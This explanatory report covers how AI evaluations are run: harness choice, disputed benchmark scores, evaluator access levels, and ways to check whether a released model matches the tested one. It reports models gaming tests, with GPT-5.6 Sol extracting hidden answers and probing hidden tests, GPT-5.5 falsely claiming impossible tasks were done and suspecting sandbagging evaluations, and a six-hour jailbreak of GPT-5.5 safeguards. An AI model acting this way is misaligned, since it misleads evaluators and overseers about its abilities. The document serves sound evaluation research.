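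Giving two harnesses the same number of tokens can put the one with longer instructions at a disadvantage. According to Liu and Han, Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. Over 100 steps that comes to 1.66 million tokens against 80,000, before counting any work on the task. If a limit of 2 million tokens included this repeated text, Claude Code would have only about 340,000 left for the task. A limit in dollars would reduce the disadvantage, because developers charge less for text that a model has just processed.

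Even so, the same result can cost much more in one harness than in another. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in the pass rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that tokens per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40 between harnesses running the same model. Pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, and only the largest gap was distinguishable from zero.

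For repeatable attacks, OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of one success. If independent attempts each cost c dollars and succeed with probability p, that cost is c/p. An attack that costs $20 a try and works 4% of the time costs $500 per success on average. The model would look nearly harmless in a table of pass rates, but many criminals could afford $500.

### What a failed test can prove

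Success and failure do not carry equal weight in a test of ability. Let C(B) be the best average score that any harness could draw from a model within a budget B, and let S(H, B) be its average score in one particular harness H. Then

S(H, B) ≤ C(B)

for every harness, including the developer's. If a model breaks into a test network in the evaluator's plain loop, and the transcript shows no reward hacking, it has the ability, and a run in Codex could add little to that conclusion. If the model fails, the evaluator knows only that it failed in that harness with that budget.

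OpenAI's request for a baseline is therefore most persuasive when an evaluator is about to report that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A score from the evaluator's own harness is only a lower bound. It may be well below what the model can do if the score was still rising when the budget ran out, if the transcripts show the model losing track of its earlier work, or if the harness lacks a memory feature that ordinary customers have. A result from Codex is also a lower bound. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with OpenAI's preferred settings, and it would have been badly wrong to treat that score as the model's limit.

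For comparing models, though, a fixed harness of the evaluator's own has an advantage. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, avoids product harnesses because they change between releases, which makes old scores impossible to reproduce. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day. But using the same software for every model doesn't guarantee equal treatment, since a rule that discards reasoning does more damage to a model that relies on it. ARC Prize now plans to publish labeled scores from both of its harnesses. That seems the right response, because scores from the standard harness and the adapter measure different things.

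Running both harnesses also helps an evaluator find faults in its own. If the model does much better in the developer's harness, the evaluator can compare transcripts, identify the feature responsible, add it and test again. If the model does better in the evaluator's, the developer's published figures may be too low. If the scores are close, the harness is less likely to be hiding an ability, though both runs could still share a faulty task or scorer.

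Reporting only the higher score tends to overstate a model's performance. Suppose two harnesses are equally good and each score varies by chance, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the higher score will exceed the true mean by σ/√π, or about 0.56σ. If σ is 3 points, that is about 1.7 points. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the harness on a set of development tasks and scoring the model on others, as METR does.

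An evaluator that can't run every task on both harnesses could run the developer's harness on a sample. By Liu and Han's calculation, a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, and reliably detecting a 5-point difference would take about 445 tasks. A small sample wouldn't help much in deciding whether Claude Code is slightly better than ReAct, but it would very probably reveal a gap as large as GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3.

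## What can go wrong when the tested company supplies the test equipment?

The argument for separate tools is that a developer gains more from some results than others, its test setup involves many choices that can change the score, and outsiders cannot see most of those choices. The published score can therefore mislead readers even if nobody at the company has lied.

Uneven attention to faults is enough to produce this result. Suppose a setup has two faults, one that lowers the score by 5 points and one that raises it by 5, so the score is right by accident. If disappointed staff look for whatever is holding the model back and fix only the first fault, the score ends up 5 points too high, even though their one change was a correction they could defend.

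### Who gains from the result

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a memo by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues on dividing this work between governments, companies and others, finds conflicts of interest for both AI companies and outside evaluators. A company that develops tests for its own products has a reason to make them favourable, especially if regulators will use the results. But an outside evaluator that needs a steady supply of work from AI companies also has a reason to please them, even if it writes its own harness.

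The memo compares four arrangements for developing a test. A government institute can do it alone, work with contractors, or leave it to independent groups with grants, or the AI company can do it itself. Thurnherr and colleagues would first ask who is capable of developing a particular test and then who is suitable. They want publicly accountable bodies to do more where a risk is grave and both companies and outside evaluators have competing incentives. They accept that this is expensive and that companies hold much of the expertise.

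OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 shows how unsettled a company's own figures can be. As Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, reported from archived copies of the announcement, several scores changed within hours and some changed back:

| Score | First version | That evening | Next day |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
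| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (hacking), GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |

Some of the changes favoured models other than Astra. The new ExploitBench figure made Astra's predecessor look better, and two Anthropic models gained 1.5 and 1.9 points on a health benchmark. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the exact model version, harness and run. That could explain several of these changes, but the ExploitBench score doubled because someone had used a reasoning level that customers could not buy.

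An evaluator with its own harness and fixed settings would have avoided the ExploitBench mistake. But it couldn't have checked the hallucination rate, which came from a benchmark internal to OpenAI, because a harness is no use to an outsider without the questions. Two Stanford researchers complained to Forlini that the accompanying technical document didn't even give the number of questions.

### How many choices there are

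In *Why benchmarking is hard*, Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of models, looked at four popular programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Each program used different wording or settings. When Epoch varied the prompt and the sampling temperature (which controls how random the answers are), one model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. With so few questions, chance alone could explain that range.

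Other choices had larger effects. On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of software faults, changing the harness changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own programming interface and the standard one. An evaluator that wrote its whole harness itself could still understate a model's score by that much if it used the wrong interface.

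Developers also change how they run a test from one release to the next. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4 it used all 500, dropped the tool and turned reasoning off. It turned reasoning on again for Opus 4.6 and averaged 25 trials instead of the 5 it had used for Opus 4.5. The extra trials make the average steadier without pushing it up or down, but the change in reasoning could easily have raised the score. Part of the apparent progress between those models may therefore come from the setup.

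According to Epoch AI, OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 problems when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because of trouble with its infrastructure. A score of 70% on the remaining 477 could mean anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on the full set. That range is small but wide enough to reverse the order of two close competitors.

A common harness deals with this problem well. Epoch AI runs models in Inspect with consistent settings, and publishes its task code and, for most of its benchmarks, the full logs. Epoch measured 55% on GPQA-Diamond for a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet for which Anthropic had reported 65%. It attributed the gap to different settings, but couldn't identify them because organisations that publish scores often don't report their prompt or temperature.

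In its later review of benchmarking, Epoch AI found that developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond match those of independent runs, so that gap is not typical of the test. Its setup is simple, so a developer's choices have little effect on the score. Tests of agents have much more complex setups, and evaluators now rely on these tests to judge dangerous abilities.

### The two scores for o3

FrontierMath is Epoch's benchmark of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved over 25% of them, when no other model had solved more than about 2%. Four months later, Epoch tested the o3 that OpenAI had just released, and it solved roughly 10% (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*).

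OpenAI had also paid for the test. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and could see the solutions to all but a reserved set of 50. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know this, and Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public. The two had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders could not check.

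The 25% score was probably real under the conditions OpenAI used. OpenAI's research chief had said at the launch that the score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a lot of computing on each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, a reprinted TechCrunch story, adds that OpenAI's December results included a lower figure that matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that the gap might be due to OpenAI using a stronger harness, more computing, or different problems, since OpenAI had used a set of 180 and Epoch a later set of 290.

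The change of problems is unlikely to explain the whole difference in scores. A score of 25% on 180 problems means o3 solved 45. If the later set contained all 180 and o3 failed every one of the 110 added problems, it would still have scored 15.5%.

The model had changed too. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised* quotes an OpenAI employee who said the company had optimised the released version for cost and usefulness. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reported that ARC Prize also found the released o3 significantly weaker than the December preview on its reasoning tests.

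Epoch therefore found the gap by using its own setup, but only once it had access to the model, and it couldn't explain the gap. After a similar gap appeared for the smaller o3-mini, which scored 11% in Epoch's test, Epoch's lead mathematician, Glazer, wrote that "we don't actually know what the higher scores mean". To find out, Epoch would have needed OpenAI's logs and settings, and access to the December model.

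### Llama 4 and the best of 27

In the Llama 4 case, Meta controlled only the model and did not supply a test harness. The organisation LMArena ran the test site, Chatbot Arena, and collected the votes. Users see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. LMArena turns the votes into a rating with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one.

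In April 2025 Meta entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" in LMArena's ranking, where it came second. The downloadable version later placed 32nd, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. LMArena said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the entry to appeal to human voters.

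Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Its departing chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. The votes were genuine, so nobody could have detected the substitution from the test alone. Users noticed it when they compared the entry's chatty, emoji-filled answers with those of the public model.

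The entry was also one of many from Meta. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the company had tested 27 private variants on the site in the month before Llama 4's release. LMArena let a few companies do this and keep the scores of unreleased variants private.

Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names to show how much chance alone can add when a company keeps only its best score. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical entries would on average score about 22 points too high. Real variants also differ in quality, so a company can gain more by picking the one that voters like best. For example, two versions of a larger model scored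 1,059 and 1,097.

The study's estimates of the total advantage are less reliable. Its summary of findings gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, but the text gives about 50 points from 20. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the numbers behind the 100-point claim did not come from Chatbot Arena. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. LMArena also replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Willison pointed out that this doesn't answer the main complaint, since a company can still use the scores to choose which model to release.

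Singh and colleagues propose publishing every entry's score permanently and limiting how many variants a company can test at once. An independent evaluator could adopt the same rule by recording every run it starts, including the ones it later discards.

### Who decides what counts as a success

Scoring can also go wrong, even when the harness works properly. METR lowered its estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6 to correct for reward hacking. It could do this only because it had the transcripts and was free to overrule the scorer. With only a list of passes and failures, it would have had no grounds for the correction.

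The next case was worse. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in its ReAct harness. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests. The estimate then depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs:

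| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

Leaving the runs out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a far bigger difference than METR found when it compared its own harnesses with Claude Code and Codex.

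The model cheated in this test even though METR owned the harness. METR suspects that a harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks affect how often a model cheats. METR could still publish all three estimates because it had the transcripts and did the scoring. An evaluator using Codex could have done the same if it kept control of the tasks, transcripts and scoring, but an evaluator that ran its own harness and accepted a developer's scorer could not.

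### Developers' knowledge, open code and outsiders' mistakes

Defenders of supplied tools can reply that the developer knows its model best, and this is often true of how to connect to it. When Epoch AI ran openly available models through different hosting companies, some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. One service did not receive the setting for how much reasoning the model should do, so its "low", "medium" and "high" results were all the same. An evaluator can use the developer's own service as a reference, as Epoch suggests, and adopt the developer's recommended settings without letting the developer supply the rest of the test equipment.

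Open source code better addresses the worry about hidden choices. Anyone can read the prompts and retry rules in the public version of Codex, and an evaluator can compare two releases line by line. But the code only shows how a run would go, not how many runs the developer made or which model they used. Publishing the harness would have settled one of Epoch's guesses about o3, but Chatbot Arena's users would have learned nothing about Llama 4 from it.

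Independent tests can have serious faults too. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) audited ten popular benchmarks for agents. In seven, a pass did not reliably mean that the agent had done the task. Seven had faults in the tasks themselves, such as shortcuts or impossible requests, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results. They estimate that these faults can make an agent's score wrong by up to 100% in relative terms.

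One of the ten, τ-bench, includes airline tasks that are meant to be impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, where the agent should refuse. The scorer also accepted empty replies on these tasks, so an agent that always returned an empty reply scored 38% on the airline tasks, higher than an agent built on GPT-4o. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics chips, overstated agents' ability to write correct code by 31 percentage points because its checks missed many cases.

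Errors can also make agents look worse than they are. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traced seven recorded failures, 4.7% of the total, to broken tasks. Some of these tasks sent the agent to search engines that no longer worked or to pages that blocked automated visitors.

FrontierMath had more serious faults. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of its problems, and the corrected version released in June addressed errors in 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed. Both competing scores for o3 therefore came from a faulty test. Changing the harness could not have fixed this, because the errors were in the problems and their answers, which Epoch had produced.

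These errors weaken the case for trusting outsiders simply because they are outsiders. The developer's tools are no safer on that account, since a developer that runs a public benchmark gets the same errors. The errors are a reason to prefer tests that other people can inspect. Because τ-bench was public, Zhu and colleagues could run it on an agent that does nothing, but nobody outside OpenAI can try that on its internal hallucination test. However, public tasks can end up in a model's training data.

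### How to rely on a harness that someone else built

In 1968 Davis allowed auditors to use a client's program if they took their own copy, tested it, obtained the records and were present when it ran. An evaluator could use a company's test harness on similar terms if they also scored the results independently, because a harness, unlike a program that lists old debts, often includes a scorer.

1. Keep a fixed copy. The evaluator gets the source code, builds the program from it and records a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a file. Automatic updates stay off until the test is over. The copy should include the prompts and default settings, since a change to either can alter the score. If customers already have a newer version, the report should mention it.

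2. Test the copy on cases with known answers. The evaluator can replace the model with a script that sends prepared replies, so that any surprise must come from the equipment. If the script solves 12 tasks out of 20, the harness should report 12. Other scripts can do nothing, give a wrong answer in the right format, or give a right answer in an unusual one. A script that sends an overlong reply or a malformed command will show whether the harness retries, gives up or drops the run from the count.

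3. Run it oneself. The evaluator uses its own machines and decides beforehand how many attempts each task gets. A small recording program between the harness and the model saves every request and reply, so the transcripts don't depend on what the harness chooses to log. The number of recorded runs should match the number in the results, and the tokens should roughly match the developer's bill.

4. Score independently. When a run ends, the evaluator copies the finished files out of the sandbox and checks them with its own scorer on another machine. The right answers never go into the sandbox, where the model might find them. People then read a sample of the passes and failures, along with every run that a search has flagged as suspicious.

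A known-answer test can miss a fault if it uses too few cases. If a fault affects a fraction f of tasks, the chance that n randomly chosen cases all miss it is (1 − f)^n. For a fault affecting 5% of tasks, it takes 59 cases to bring that chance below 5%. Random cases are a poor way to find rare faults, so the evaluator should also choose cases where faults are likely, such as the last task in a file or a reply that reaches the length limit.

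Independent scoring also lets the evaluator show how it reached the final score. Suppose the supplied harness reports 60 passes on 100 tasks. The evaluator's scorer confirms 54 of them and accepts 3 answers that the harness rejected for their format, for a total of 57. Reviewers then disallow 5 of the 57 for reward hacking, leaving 52. A reader who disagrees with the reviewers can still use the 57, and the developer can see which of its 60 passes are in dispute.

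This procedure would catch a scorer that rewards empty replies, a harness that loses failed runs, and a model that finds the answer file. It would not have caught Meta's customised entry, because it fixes the version of the harness but not the version of the model. It also assumes that the developer will give the evaluator a copy of the harness. If the harness runs only on the developer's servers, the evaluator can still send it known cases and rescore the finished files, but can't confirm which version ran or whether it received every transcript. The evaluator should then describe the result as a check of the developer's own test, and use a plain harness of its own for any claim it wants readers to accept independently.

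## What stays in the developer's hands when the evaluator owns the tools?

An evaluator can write its own harness, run its own sandbox and score the results, but its requests still go to a model on the developer's computers. The developer decides which version answers, which safeguards are on, how many requests the evaluator can send and how much of the model's reasoning it can read.

An evaluator with its own staff and software still depends on the developer for the right version to test, as the UK AI Security Institute found when it attacked GPT-5.5's protections against misuse for hacking. Its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and OpenAI then made several changes to the safeguards. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 (the safety document that accompanies a release), the version OpenAI gave the institute had a configuration problem, so the institute couldn't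 verify that the final safeguards worked.

### What the developer decides

Evaluators who test a model before release often get a checkpoint, a copy saved during training. OpenAI describes the copy of GPT-5.5 that Apollo Research tested as a "representative checkpoint" of the final model, and outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's word for that. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn that a model can change significantly in the last 20 working days before release. Giving evaluators more time improves the test but increases the risk that they are testing an outdated version.

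An evaluator testing whether an attacker could get past a model's safeguards needs them set exactly as they will be for customers. Measuring what the model can do requires a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse, because refusals count as failures. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 hacking tasks and completes 35 of the other 70. It scores 35%, but its ability is nearer 50% if the refused tasks are no harder than the rest.

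Evaluators may have very little time with a model. Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, less than METR usually needs for one time-horizon estimate. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less usually find only obvious problems, because they can't adapt their methods or rerun failed tests. Limits on the number of requests also restrict how often an evaluator can repeat a task.

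The developer also receives the evaluator's questions, including the full text of each task and of any file the model reads. The answer key can stay with the scorer, but whenever the model succeeds, a correct solution passes through the developer's computers. If the developer keeps these records and trains on them, its next model may do better on the test without being more capable. The evaluator can ask the developer to promise not to log the test, but it can't check from outside whether the developer has kept the promise. Writing new tasks for every model avoids the problem but is expensive. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends test environments that stop the developer from watching or influencing the tests, so that it can't teach its models to pass them.

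### Three levels of access to a model

Charnock and colleagues divide access to a model into three kinds. With black-box access, the evaluator sends requests and reads the output. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's workings, such as the probability it gave each token. White-box access includes the activations (the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text) and the gradients, which show how small changes to the model would affect its output.

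They combine these with information and time into three access levels, and relate the levels to the standards in the European Union's code of practice. The last column of this table partly follows from what each level leaves out.

| Level | What the developer provides | What the evaluator can do | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Several checkpoints, a helpful-only version, reasoning traces, filters that the evaluator can turn off, the system prompt, and at least 20 working days | Run its own harness and tasks, read the traces, attack the safeguards | Behaviour that no test prompt happens to trigger; what the model could do after further training |
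| AL2 | All of AL1, plus fine-tuning, token probabilities, sampling settings, the filters' responses, and a detailed account of the developer's test methods | Train the model on its own data to bring out a suppressed ability, measure probabilities directly, aim attacks at weak points in the filters | What happens inside the model; the developer's full test reports and transcripts |
| AL3 | All of AL2, plus activations, gradients, the filters themselves, full internal reports, details of the training data, and more than 20 working days | Search the model's internal signals for signs of deception, alter its internal state, retrain it towards a goal of the evaluator's choosing | The company's other models; proof that its account of training is complete |

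Token probabilities show how access can make up for a shortage of time. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, and the true figure is 50%. If the evaluator can read only the answers, asking 100 times gives an estimate with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If the model answers immediately with a single token, one request that returns the probabilities gives the figure almost exactly. This doesn't work for long tasks, where success depends on thousands of tokens.

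The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted less than a week, well short of the time allowed even at AL1. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. They thought AL2 was clearly feasible for developers.

Developers have reasons to limit access. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a helpful-only version could assist a real attack if someone stole or misused it. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on their own servers and recording what evaluators do. Information is easier to give, but evaluators often can't verify it. OpenAI once assured METR that its findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. That was better than silence, but METR still had to rely on OpenAI's reading of those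 results.

### From one model to the whole company

An evaluator could have complete access to one model and know nothing about a more dangerous one in use elsewhere in the company. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits of whole companies, using four "AI Assurance Levels".

| Level | Access and tools | What auditors can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months with versions of one system; private tests, some attacks on safeguards, company statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment |
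| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, interviews, reruns of some company tests | Careless practice; cherry-picked results; differences between the audited and deployed models | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to every model, constant monitoring, authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware suppliers |
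| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography |

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 immediately achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-year and thought AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be possible in 2027 with heavy investment. Some of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more access, but they openly acknowledge how little audits at the lower levels can establish.

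At AAL-1, for example, auditors might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They would largely be taking the company's word that this was the system it meant to release, because checks that the two match begin at AAL-2. Even if the model itself stays the same, users can see different behavior after release if the company relaxes a filter, connects a new tool or routes some of them to another model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift.

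### Is the released model the one the evaluator tested?

Auditors in the 1960s had to find out whether the program they tested was the one the client had used, and evaluators have to find out whether the model they tested is the one the developer released. An evaluator with the weights could compare their hash with that of the released version. Without the weights, it has to infer the model's identity from its behaviour.

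Even the developer may not always know when its model is performing worse than it should. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's responses worse. They affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). Tests run in those weeks could have understated the model's ability, whoever owned the testing tools.

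Most research on this problem concerns companies that sell access to other people's models and might save money by substituting a cheaper one. A simple check is to collect many answers from each version and measure how closely they match. Let k be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. One measure of the difference between the tested version P and the released version Q is

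MMD² = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

where E means the average, p and p′ are answers from P, and q and q′ are answers from Q. If pairs of answers match at 12 positions on average whether they come from the same version or different ones, the result is 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If answers from different versions match at only 9 positions, it is 6. To judge whether a difference of that size could be luck, the evaluator shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates.

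Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that this kind of test often failed. When 20% of the answers came from a compressed version of the same model, the test raised an alarm about 5% of the time, no more often than it would for an honest provider. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style did no better than guessing at detecting compressed models, and asking the models about themselves revealed the model family but not the size or compression. Benchmark scores were nearly identical for the two versions, at 78.2% and 77.8% on a general knowledge test for one large model. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

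*API-TAIL*, a method from October 2026, is better at catching a provider that replaces only some answers. It measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the claimed model:

z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √Σσₜ²

Here sₜ is the surprise at token t, Hₜ is the model's expected surprise at that point, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for this shift before counting the answers with z above 3. *API-TAIL* (2026) reports false alarms on at most 6.9% of audits for each of 26 honest services. When 10% of 200 requests went to a substitute, the method detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

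In one of the remaining settings it never did. The substitute there was the previous release of the same model family, and that kind of difference matters most to someone comparing a late checkpoint with a final release. The experiments replaced no more than a quarter of the answers, and a complete replacement would probably be easier to catch. The larger obstacle is that the method needs the claimed model's weights to calculate z, so an outsider can use it to check a company that hosts an open model, but not to check GPT-6.2 or Claude.

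An evaluator doesn't need the weights if it only wants to know whether a model has changed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These vary slightly from request to request, so the method averages them over several requests and compares the averages from two periods:

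S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token i in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of tokens. If S is much larger than random shuffling of the results would produce, something has changed. In laboratory tests this could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

The researchers followed 189 services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None was on OpenAI's 19 services, and 34 involved models with public weights. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

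Only 23% of the reachable services returned token probabilities. Cai and colleagues list Anthropic among the companies that didn't provide them in March 2025. A developer can also stop returning them or refuse very short requests. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) get around this by using only the text. They look for prompts on which a model is almost equally inclined to begin with either of two tokens, so that it still returns both across repeated requests when randomness is set to its minimum. Even a small change to the model tends to break the tie, so that only one of the tokens appears. If the two tokens are equally likely, three requests to an unchanged model have a one-in-four chance of all returning the same token, but the chance of this happening on each of five independent prompts is about 1 in 1,000.

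With five such prompts, the researchers found lasting changes on 8 of 53 services in 23 days. One provider, Together AI, confirmed in its public changelog that it had replaced a Mistral model with an entirely different one. The method failed on two services that hid the reasoning trace, because the model's first output token was in the hidden part.

An evaluator of a closed model could use either method by saving a set of responses during the test and sending the same prompts after release. Matching responses would be reassuring, but a difference would be hard to interpret because the public version may have a new system prompt or run on different hardware, and only the developer could say which change was responsible. The evaluator would learn more if the developer kept the tested version available and the evaluator could run the most important tasks on both versions.

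Secure hardware could directly prove that the public service runs the same model the evaluator tested. Some recent chips can run a model in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, and sign a statement identifying the software and weights inside. The evaluator would record the identifier during the test and compare it with the one from the public service, without seeing the weights. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model this way on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at a time, the chip produced 2.9% fewer tokens per second and took 16% longer to begin each answer than it did without the sealed area.

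That overhead seems acceptable, but one small model on one chip is very different from a leading model spread across many. The developer would also have to use the system for its real customers, since a signature from a machine reserved for evaluators would provide no evidence about the machines that serve everyone else. Users would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### What the reasoning traces added

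Even with the right model version and a good harness, an evaluator can misread the result if the model behaves differently because it suspects a test. Apollo Research's work on GPT-5.5 shows why evaluators want to read the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

Apollo was testing for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. It gave GPT-5.5 questions along with a reason to fail them, such as information suggesting that a high score might lead the developer to remove its abilities or block its release. An earlier model, GPT-5, had sandbagged in similar tests, according to Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*. GPT-5.5 did not sandbag, and it scored 99.6% in one test where it had an incentive to score below 50%.

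The reasoning traces made this less reassuring. In 52% of the samples from that test, they showed moderate or strong signs that the model suspected its behaviour was being tested, and in some the model called it a "sandbagging/deception eval". In the comparison condition, which had no incentive to fail, the figure was 0%, so the incentive had apparently made the model suspicious. A model that would sandbag to avoid a real threat might still answer honestly if it thought the threat was staged.

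The other 48% of samples, which had no clear signs of suspicion, are more encouraging. Only 0.4% of all answers were wrong, so even if every wrong answer came from these samples, the model was right in more than 99% of them. But a model can be suspicious without writing it down. Forkast reported that when a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, expressed less awareness of being tested, Apollo warned that the model might be less aware or that its awareness might be less visible to evaluators. Examining the activations could help distinguish these possibilities, but that requires the access Charnock and colleagues reserve for AL3.

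Apollo could have made some of its findings without reasoning traces. An evaluator could establish from the model's answers that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. But Apollo needed the traces to find the suspicion, because the answers in the sandbagging test were almost all correct and gave no sign of it. OpenAI says it has made reasoning traces available to Apollo and METR for its evaluations since GPT-5, but both evaluators still depend on OpenAI's willingness to keep sharing them.

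### Protecting the weights and the questions together

Developers don't want outsiders to copy their weights, and evaluators don't want developers to see their questions. A sealed area on a chip could, in principle, protect both. The two sides would first inspect the program that runs the test. The chip would then prove that it had loaded exactly that program. Only then, the developer would release the key to its encrypted weights, and the evaluator would release the key to its encrypted questions. The full transcripts would go only to the evaluator, which would need them because a score alone would hide reward hacking.

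OpenMined, a non-profit that makes privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Brundage and colleagues report that the pilot used OpenMined's PySyft software and secure areas on H100 chips, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that such tools still need to be more efficient and easier to use, and that all parties have to be online at the same time.

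In May 2026, researchers, officials and company staff met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes a solid academic consensus that deeper access allows closer scrutiny and that secure infrastructure can make such access possible. Its ideal is "double-blindness", in which the evaluator can't access the model's weights and the developer can't tell which tests the evaluator runs. It also says that companies have put in place less than is technically possible. Researchers still have to work out which tests need which level of access, and engineers have to build systems efficient enough to use.

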